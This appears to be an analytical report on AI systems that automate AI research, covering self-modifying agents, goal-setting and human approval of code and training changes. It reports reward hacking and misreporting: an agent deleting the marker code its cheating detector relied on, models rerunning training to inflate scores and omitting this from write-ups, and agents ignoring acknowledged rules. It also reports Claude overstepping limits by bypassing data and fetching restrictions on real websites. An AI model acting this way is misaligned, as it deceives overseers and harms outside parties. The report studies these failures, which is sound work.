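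Other systems in this family vary in how much they can edit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups hyperagents with Gödel Agent, an earlier system that can also edit its method of modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive each lineage of agents is, and Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

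### SEAL, which changes its own weights

All these agents run on models whose weights stay the same. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method by which a model writes its own training material. Given a new text, the model produces a "self-edit", which may restate the information in other forms and specify training settings. A training program then uses the self-edit to make lasting changes to the model's weights.

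A second loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes some, the software applies them, and a test measures how well the updated model does the task. Self-edits that led to good results become examples for the next round of training. The model has no control over what the test covers.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold. SEAL restricts self-edits to training data and settings, which the model enters into a template that people wrote. The procedure that turns this data and these settings into new weights is also fixed.

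In one respect, SEAL's changes are harder to supervise than a hyperagent's, even though these limits make it seem more constrained. People can read a change to a scaffold as code. They can read a self-edit too, but its effect is spread across the weights, and they can't tell by looking what else the model has learned from it. The reward covers only the chosen task, so the score would stay the same if, for example, the new training made the model slightly worse at refusing dangerous requests.

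### ASI-Arch and automated architecture discovery

ASI-Arch, which Xu and colleagues built, designs architectures without a preset list of options to choose from. It works on linear attention, which takes less computation than the attention in a standard transformer because the model keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of going back over all of it. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

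In each round, one AI module reads about earlier experiments, looks up relevant ideas in a library drawn from about 100 papers, and writes the code for a new design. Other models check that the design is new and the code is sound. A second module trains a small network with it and fixes any errors, and a third writes up what the result shows for later rounds. The system then ranks the designs by a score that people wrote:

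Fitness = ⅓ × (*σ*(improvement in loss) + *σ*(improvement on benchmarks) + *J*)

The loss measures how badly a network predicts text. The function *σ* flattens out for large improvements so that neither measurement can dominate. *J* is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model gives for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 achieved what Xu and colleagues call state-of-the-art results. Five went on to a final test at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

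An earlier version of the paper had the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go. The results are much more modest. The best finalist averaged 52.01 on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, both designed by humans. It is hard to know how much of this gain is noise, because Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers developed to improve on DeltaNet, scored more than half a point below DeltaNet in the same comparison.

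There are also signs that the search fitted its designs to its own tests. The best finalist gained 1.52 points on the eight accuracy tests that guided the search but only 0.25 on six new ones. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, but the five finalists needed at least 42% more memory than DeltaNet. They were also 18 to 32% slower to train, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the same computing time.

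A language model sorted the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 best designs by origin and traced 48.6% to the library of human papers, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and 6.6% to neither. Human researchers also build mostly on papers and past experiments, which weakens another objection, that the system had few ideas of its own. The library doesn't need human editors either, since one that GPT-5.5 compiled worked about as well as the original in a later test.

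None of this changed ASI-Arch itself. It ran mainly on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and the networks it designed were far too small to replace them. It automated a kind of research whose results people or other systems could one day choose to use in building its successors.

The newest successor, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), used fewer resources. It was a team of 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. Each had a background in a different field and kept private notes, and all could read a shared record of results. A selection rule picked one agent at a time to propose a design, favouring those that had recently contributed most but sometimes picking others. The rule was again the upper confidence bound, but this time people had chosen it. Two AI reviewers then criticised the proposal, and another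 agent wrote the code. The team trained and tested 63 designs in 80 rounds.

Its best design adds a second, simpler memory to a recent model called Gated DeltaNet-2. The simpler memory learns first, and the original one then corrects the remaining error. An earlier version used the opposite order, which improved text prediction but hurt other abilities, and one of the agents worked out the better order from this failure. At 1.3 billion parameters, the design beat three human-made models in every category of test. All the models were trained with equal compute, so architectures that needed more compute to process the same text were given less of it. The margins were small. On common-sense questions, for example, the design scored 54.5%, against 53.9% for the next best model.

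### Who controls the evaluator

| System | What it could alter | What people had fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | A combination of listed network parts | The list, the training method and the accuracy test |
| AlphaEvolve | A program that the user supplies | The problem, the evaluator and the search procedure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | The weights, the benchmarks, the choice of parents and the prompt for proposing changes |
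| Hyperagents | Their scaffold, including the code that makes changes | The weights, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds and (except in one experiment) the choice of parents |
| SEAL | Its own weights, through training data and settings | The task, the reward, the template and the training procedure |
| ASI-Arch | The attention design of small, separate networks | The training data, the score and the AI models that run the system |
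| Liu and colleagues' team | The memory design of small, separate networks | The rest of the network, the score, the compute and the order of work |

People chose the final score in every case. Zhang and colleagues set up hyperagents so that they could not modify their evaluator, partly for convenience and partly as a safety measure to prevent gaming. They suggest that future versions might modify evaluation and eventually even hardware.

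Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters. They scored each design by its average improvement over the starting model in three areas:

*U* = ⅓ × ((*L*₀ − *L*) / *s*₁ + (*Q* − *Q*₀) / *s*₂ + (*R* − *R*₀) / *s*₃)

*L* is the loss, *Q* is accuracy on common-sense questions and *R* is success at retrieving facts from a long text. The zeros mark the starting model's results, and each *s* puts a measurement on a common scale. When the team repeated the search with language prediction as the only target, the agents found a different architecture that was much better at one of the two prediction tests but worse at common-sense questions and retrieval. The agents worked in the same way both times, so the people who wrote the score largely determined which kind of model came out, without designing any of it. The team ran each search only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

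Some systems write evaluators for other systems. In the robotics experiments, hyperagents wrote the reward functions that a simulated robot learned from, so in a sense they set the robot's objective. But people had decided how to measure the robot's movement, and that measure determined which reward functions counted as good.

In ASI-Arch, a language model's judgment makes up a third of the fitness score. The judge becomes more important as the search goes on, because large improvements in loss and benchmarks add less and less to that score. Xu and colleagues intended this shift, and they cite the judge's steadily rising ratings as a sign that the search was still making progress. The ratings could also have risen because the system was learning what the judge rates highly.

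Some systems change their own evaluator. In a self-rewarding language model, the same network writes answers, grades them and trains on the ones it graded highly, so each round of training changes how it grades as well as how it answers. Chen and colleagues report that such loops end up exploiting their own evaluators. They rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, and find that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. This gives developers a practical reason, besides safety, to keep the evaluator outside the loop. Even in a self-rewarding loop, people normally write the grading instructions, so the system hasn't chosen its objective from scratch.

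### Gaming the score

The clearest case of cheating comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose language model sometimes faked tool use. It would write that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that didn't do this. To detect faked calls, they had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the model produced these markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points.

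One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing fake tool calls from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model still faked tool calls, but it had no markers to imitate, so the checker found nothing wrong.

The researchers had hidden the checker from the agent. They found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the checking code was visible, so hiding it helped but didn't prevent the cheating. The checker relied on a record that the agent's own code produced, and by rewriting that code the agent in effect changed how it was evaluated.

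It is unclear whether the model meant to cheat. The new code contains the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a programmer might write when tidying up. Either way, the search would have kept the change because it raised the score. A busy human reviewer might have approved it for the same reason, or because it looked like routine maintenance.

ASI-Arch's designers expected something similar. A network meant to predict the next word can score very well if a flaw in its architecture lets it see that word. They therefore rejected any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, assuming that such a low loss wasn't genuine. At the next stage, they changed the later words in a text and checked that the network's processing of the earlier ones stayed the same. These checks work because the designers knew in advance which flaw to look for.

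A score can mislead without any cheating. During their search, Liu and colleagues used a quick substitute for the full retrieval test, on which the winning design raised the score by 21 points, from 28.9% to 50%. On the full test at the same model size, the design raised the score by only 4 points, from 25.8% to 29.8%. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the best of 63 candidates, because the winner's score is probably due partly to luck.

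Fixing the goal from outside therefore gives people less control than it appears to. It stops a system from rewriting the test, but the system can still change what the test measures, or improve in ways that only the test rewards. Keeping the record of tool calls where the agent couldn't edit it would have prevented the trick with the markers, but not the inflated retrieval score. The researchers discovered that inflation by running a second test that the search had never used.

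## Who sets the goals

The designers of AlphaEvolve and the hyperagents set the goal by defining a score. In a company that trains frontier models, goals range from broad to narrow, and different parties can set them. The broadest is what to work on, such as making the next model better at reading long documents. The next is which approach to take, perhaps a kind of attention that needs less compute. The narrowest are the hundreds of decisions about what to do next, such as whether to rerun a failed experiment or look at the data first.

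In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic describes its employees' careers as moving through similar levels. Newcomers get a task that someone else has specified, like fixing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, like finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude has reached the middle level, where it can work out the method for a goal that people supply, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

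In the scenario in Anthropic's essay, people spend most of their time setting directions, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude does the rest. The Decoder, a news site about AI, got this backwards when it summarised the essay as saying that people would be responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

### Goals fixed in advance

Claude gets its best results, such as its 52-fold speedup of a small model's training code, when people have already set the goal and decided how to score the results. In that test, Claude chooses the approach and every step as it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Correctness checks show whether each attempt works and timing shows whether it is faster, but few research questions have results this easy to judge.

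Anthropic has also sorted real sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging flag causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days.

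Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Such a judge could miss a mistake that the user also missed, and it may be lenient towards work that resembles its own. The mix of tasks also changes, and engineers may have learned which problems are worth giving to Claude. The 50-point rise is probably too large for these effects to explain fully. But even the "open-ended" tasks began with an engineer who wanted a problem solved, such as the crashing jobs, which were already urgent before Claude was involved.

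### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers using sessions from January to March 2026 in which staff had worked with Claude on an open problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken the session in an unproductive direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

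These percentages don't show that Claude now has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of winning. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results together allow a rough estimate. Suppose a researcher goes astray at a fraction *p* of all such moments, and the model wins 64% of those and 20% of the others. It would do as well as the researcher overall if

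0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 0.68. The model would come out ahead only if researchers went astray more than two thirds of the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that.

The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage alone, since every model was tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, chance could move each figure by eight or nine points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The improvement is also at the smallest level of goal, because in every session somebody had already decided that the crash or the bad score was worth investigating.

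### Choosing the approach

More freedom came with the project on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, in which agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two researchers closed 23%. The share closed has a simple formula:

share = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak supervisor's score, *c* is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's score when it learns from the weak supervisor. If *w* were 60 and *c* were 80, the researchers' methods would have raised the strong model's score to 64.6, and the agents' methods would have raised it to 79.4.

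The researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work. According to Anthropic, the agents then had five more days, with several working in parallel to propose hypotheses, test them and share their findings. The strong model had only 4 billion parameters and the weak one half a billion, which may be why the result didn't transfer cleanly to production models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating "this kind of research" is already practical. The words "this kind" matter because people had defined a scale from 0 to 1 for measuring progress on this problem.

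*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that were asked to reduce one fault at a time in a model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Guidance from experienced researchers didn't improve the agents' results, so advice from people may no longer help on problems of this kind. But people still chose, in advance, the benchmarks that determined whether a fix had worked.

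However, a fixed score doesn't guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique humans had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that technique or had internet access.

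GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much its technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models didn't fully solve the task either, though they had probably read the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several bad experiments. These models already had the idea, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

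The agents in Anthropic's project had to beat what two people could do in a week, while those in Epoch AI's had to match an invention that had already been shown to work. Most human researchers trying to invent a training method in the same time would presumably fail too. Still, the contrast suggests that agents are better at improving on a week's work than at matching a good published result.

### When nobody can write down the score

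In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a fixed score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 each for model use, and further credit for experiments.

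The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but they later rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

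The agents went wrong mostly in choosing an approach. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dismissed all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, based on tests too small to support such a firm conclusion. It never started afresh, though it had more than a hundred hours left. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the flaws the authors later complained about. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

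Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the graders' complaints are specific, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own scaffold went wrong in similar ways. That agent did use its whole budget, in just over two days, but it used most of it before testing its chosen solution on a larger scale.

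OpenAI has reported a success that is hard to compare with this failure. According to The Decoder, people gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loose goal in a fairly underspecified prompt, and the model chose its own approach to post-training a smaller model, Luna, apparently saving researchers several weeks. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention this contribution. Nobody outside the company can tell how many approaches a person ruled out. Toner and colleagues complained in January that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

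### A month of short messages

The best record of how people and agents share these choices comes from a project outside the large companies. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) entered agents in a public competition to predict how human cells respond when particular genes are made less active. Over 34 days, and at a cost of about $7,700, the team raised its official score from 0.1041 to 0.2342 and rose from 608th to 123rd among 1,458 teams. One researcher steered the agents by chat, and the software's developers updated it during the campaign.

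The researcher typed 302 messages, of which 178 steered the work. Half of the steering messages were about ten words or shorter. Only 29 gave a research direction, 42 asked for changes to the system itself, and most of the rest were status checks, go-aheads, corrections and decisions about what to submit. During the researcher's longest silence, about 21 hours, the agents ran 259 evaluations and combined four refinements into an entry that set a new best score.

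People helped more by interpreting results than by contributing new methods, which Wang and colleagues had expected might be their main contribution. The official score was the average of six measures, one of which had been zero for every entry so far. That measure stays at zero until the error falls below a threshold, so the agents could reduce the error considerably without changing their score. The researcher noticed the zeros and told the system to lower the error. The agents then began to track the error directly, and the next big step added 0.0448 to the official score, about a third of the month's gain. When the researcher later suggested a specific technique, the agents tried it and the official score fell.

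The agents also had some control over the score they worked towards. The competition allowed only two official submissions a day, so they built a local substitute for the official grader and revised it whenever its scores disagreed with the official ones. Its correlation with the official score was 0.24 in the first version and 0.88 in the best one. An agent that builds its own test could drift away from what people want, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed its markers. In this case, the agents could not alter the official grader, and its scores regularly exposed errors in the substitute.

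The researcher had to state some rules only once for the system to keep following them. These were rules it could write down and check, such as never submitting anything without a request. Judgements about where to spend effort had to be repeated. The researcher asked 14 times for idle processors to be put to use, including four times after the system had built a tool for that purpose. This was a single campaign without a control group, so there is no way to know how the agents would have done without any messages.

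Across these projects, people chose the problem and kept the final say on success:

| Project | Problem | Measure of success | Approach | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | People | People | Claude | Claude |
| Weak model supervising a strong one | People | People | Agents | Agents |
| Matching a recent training method | People | People | Agents | Agents |
| Two unpublished papers | People | The papers' authors, as reviewers | Agents | Agents |
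| Virtual cell competition | People | People, with a local substitute that agents built | Agents, with directions from a researcher | Mostly agents |

### Pursuing something that nobody set

An AI system can still end up working towards a goal that no person set. The most familiar way this happens is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a model that is rewarded in training when its programs pass their tests learns to make tests pass. Usually it does that by writing a good program, but if a flaw in the tests offers an easier way, it can learn to exploit the flaw. The model doesn't need to compare several goals and choose this one for that to happen.

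In Epoch AI's experiment, for example, when the two models failed to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about one and a half points above the mean, even if the technique is useless. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, since both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, but they leave open how far it reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

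Newer models don't necessarily do less of this. METR (2026), which tests AI agents, counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Test prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

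Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they read their agents' logs and code. The agents gave up attractive claims when experiments went against them, possibly because they were writing for a critical reader and had no single score to raise. But they did depart from their instructions in other ways. The agent that couldn't build a detector in effect replaced the question by writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Having no option to submit nothing may have encouraged this. Both agents also acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think the rules got lost as the agents condensed their own records to save space, which would mean that a goal can fade without anyone deliberately replacing it.

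Similar behaviour has affected systems outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude took during tests and everyday work at the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. To reach information, it also got around restrictions on data and limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

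To choose a goal in a richer sense, a system would have to compare possible aims, settle on one and keep to it when its task changed. We would expect such a system to eventually do its assigned work worse for the sake of its own aim. Little of the public evidence fits this description. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) suggests that the models involved in earlier security incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI stayed focused on their assigned evaluations and weren't pursuing independent goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model take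 misaligned actions to complete its work.

The reported cases have a simpler explanation than a hidden aim, which is that someone set a goal and left out, or failed to enforce, limits that a person would have taken for granted. However, Anthropic is assessing its own models, and a hidden aim would be hard to spot as long as it led to the same actions as the task. The behaviour is harmful either way, since the owner of a website suffers the same damage whatever Claude was trying to achieve, but the remedy depends on the cause. Tighter permissions and better scores should help with a system that goes too far to finish its task, but they would be much less reassuring with one that had aims of its own.

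### Is research judgement one more skill?

People still choose the problems, usually on the explanation that they are better at judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. If AI systems are acquiring this research judgement as they acquire other skills, people may not keep this role for long.

Anthropic leans towards the view that models may develop "research taste" as they have developed other skills. It points out that they were once bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles and then became good at both. The next-step comparison fits this view, although it covers only small decisions. The finding that guidance from experienced researchers didn't help agents fix alignment failures fits it too.

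Newer models have also quickly overcome some supposed limits. Kirgis and colleagues supported their case by citing a complex board game at which leading models hadn't improved after 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games. Much of what the agents in the two paper projects lacked was the ability to learn from their own failures, so newer models might do better on such projects too.

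Anthropic also argues that good judgement may matter less than researchers like to think. It says that most progress between rare breakthroughs like the transformer comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. This is a plausible account of how models improve, and it suggests that a company could get a long way without many difficult choices. But somebody would still have to decide which problems are worth fixing, and the argument doesn't show that Claude could choose the goals.

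The case for a lasting gap starts from how models learn. Practice works well when feedback is prompt. A speed test can provide it within minutes, but finding out whether a research programme was worth the effort may take a year, and no company can run thousands of such programmes to generate training examples. Anthropic acknowledges that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more compute and data.

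AI reviewers might provide faster feedback. The one that Kirgis and colleagues built correctly rejected every draft, and they suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. Another automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient in the two paper projects. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that agents' papers scored close to human submissions with this tool, but warns against trusting it on its own. A model trained on its verdicts would probably learn to write papers that it rates highly.

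The need for steering didn't shrink during the virtual cell campaign. Each gain of 0.01 in the official score took about 11.5 steering messages early on and 19.1 by the end, though later gains were also harder to find. The campaign shows that these models couldn't learn judgement from a month of notes and reminders. But their weights stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't show whether training could teach judgement to their successors and close the gap.

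Results on ordinary office work are also mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Since the tasks also include graphic design, a low average doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement.

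On balance, the evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at choosing next steps, and at choosing approaches when a score is available. There is hardly any evidence of a trend in how well they choose what to work on, because none of these experiments let an AI system make that choice. In a fair test, models and research leaders would rank the same proposals, and a funder would support some from each list to see which succeeded. That would be slow and expensive, and the models would be out of date before the results came in.

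People could lose some of their say over what gets built. Anthropic reports that working with Claude has produced far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to sort them. If Claude does the sorting because it is quicker, senior staff may still choose what to build next quarter, but from a shortlist that Claude drew up.

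## Who approves changes to code, training and architecture

After people choose a project, carrying it out still involves thousands of smaller decisions. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to speed up the program that removes duplicates from the training data. The agent writes a few hundred lines of code. Automatic tests run, an AI reviewer reads the change, and the change merges, becoming part of the company's shared codebase. Weeks later, the program prepares the data for a new model.

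Suppose also that the patch wrongly treats similar sentences as duplicates. Examples of an assistant declining a dangerous request all sound alike, so the patch discards most of them, and the new model will refuse such requests less often. Several people and programs could have stopped this change, but each would have had different information.

### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that the company's records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and ordinary software generated some of the other lines. Its leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*,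 a March 2026 issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, cites a range from TIME of 70% to 90% for the code used in developing future models. These three estimates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Some of the extra code does jobs that people would never have got round to. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in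 charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to the company's own account, reported in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026). This twelvefold increase means there were twelve times as many opportunities for someone to reject a change. It doesn't mean that each engineer produced twelve times as many lines, because changes vary in size and the number of staff can change.

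### Tests and the AI reviewer

A test runs the code and compares the result with what the programmer expected. For the patch in our example, the tests would check that exact duplicates disappear and that the program still works. They would pass, because nobody thought to write a test for similar refusals.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, looking for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Looking back, the company concluded that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs had got past skilled engineers and any checks then in place, so catching a third is a real gain. But Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, and engineers who get many of them may stop taking the warnings seriously.

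The result may not carry over to the code that trains models. When a website breaks, users complain and engineers look for the bug. A patch that introduces a fault into the training data might not crash anything. Instead, the model turns out slightly worse in some respect, perhaps months later, and nobody may ever trace the problem back to the patch.

Using the same model as author and reviewer is another weakness. If Claude missed that refusals are repetitive when it wrote the patch, a second copy could easily miss it too. A model from another company might do better, though it was probably trained on much of the same data.

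The volume of code also matters. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. If it has exactly as many faults per line as human code, eight times as much code contains eight times as many faults. An extra reviewer that catches a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before.

According to Transformer, Amazon reportedly called engineers to a meeting about a "trend of incidents" caused by AI coding tools. In one incident, a faulty update took the website and app down for six hours. It isn't clear whether a person had approved the code.

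### Who signs the merge

Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code instead of typing it. In June it wrote that human code review had become a new bottleneck, so people were evidently still doing much of the reviewing. Its June essay doesn't state whether a person has to approve every merge or whether the automated reviewer is enough for some. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of pull requests (proposals to merge a change) among its "blocking interventions", which can stop a harmful action before it takes effect.

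In one well-documented case of AI-assisted engineering, people approved everything. AI-assisted engineering had produced so much new code that it overwhelmed the system Anthropic used to store and merge it, so the company built a replacement called Scion. Zinner reports that Claude helped write Scion, while a team of seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change.

Seven people could do this for one important project, but using the same method across the whole company would take far more. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 2,500 changes a day would require about 417 hours of reading, or 52 people working eight hours each. At 30,000 changes a day, it would take 625 people. The time needed for each change varies, from a glance to far more than ten minutes.

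### Training runs and new architectures

A change to training code has no effect on a model until a training run uses it. Public sources suggest that people still authorise the largest runs, as Pistillo and colleagues concluded. Whoever approves a run also accepts every change merged since the last one. At September's rate, Anthropic would merge 1.8 million changes in sixty days. Most would have nothing to do with training, but nobody could read even the relevant ones before approving the run. The approver will more likely look at the plan, the cost and the results of smaller runs. This review would reveal the missing refusals only if someone had tested a smaller model for them.

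Less is public about architecture than about code or training. No leading company appears to have published who approves a new design for its main models, what evidence that person needs, or how many of the candidate designs come from AI. Companies have a commercial reason to keep this secret, because competitors could copy a better architecture. The same concern limits what independent evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

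Training a frontier model costs so much that a person probably approves any new architecture for one. But that decision may depend heavily on earlier ones that no executive sees. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released "autoresearch", a small project that lets an agent modify the training code of a language model that trains on a single chip. The agent edits the architecture or the settings, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text. A person writes the agent's instructions but doesn't approve the edits.

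A company could run a much larger version of this and show its leaders only the winning design. The leaders could reject it, but they wouldn't know which designs had lost or why. If one of those was slightly less accurate but much easier to monitor, they couldn't choose it because they wouldn't know about it.

Approval of a minor change can also lead to a major one. Zinner describes a November 2026 paper in which researchers gave a small model several variants of its scaffold, each designed to fix a different kind of failure. They trained the model on its successful attempts with these variants, then tested it with its original scaffold. Its success rate on tasks involving several apps rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after standard training. Training had moved part of the scaffolds' benefit into the weights. A company might reasonably let agents edit scaffolds with little review,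 since anyone can undo such an edit. But it would need a separate approval before training on the results, because deleting a scaffold after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

### What "helped create itself" meant

In February 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to the announcement, the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, which is more ordinary work than designing its own successor.

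Development takes months and produces many intermediate versions, so one version can help find the bug that is holding back the next. The model's work therefore affected the model's own development, but the team chose to use it for these jobs, and OpenAI didn't claim that the model had decided how it should be trained. OpenAI also didn't say in the announcement who approved each fix, so a reader can't tell whether an engineer studied the diagnosis or simply accepted it. At the time, according to Transformer, OpenAI's best-performing model could solve only 8% of the tasks in a set of research and engineering problems that had held up work at the company. That result is old, but it suggests that a model described as "instrumental" in February could still have failed at most of these problems.

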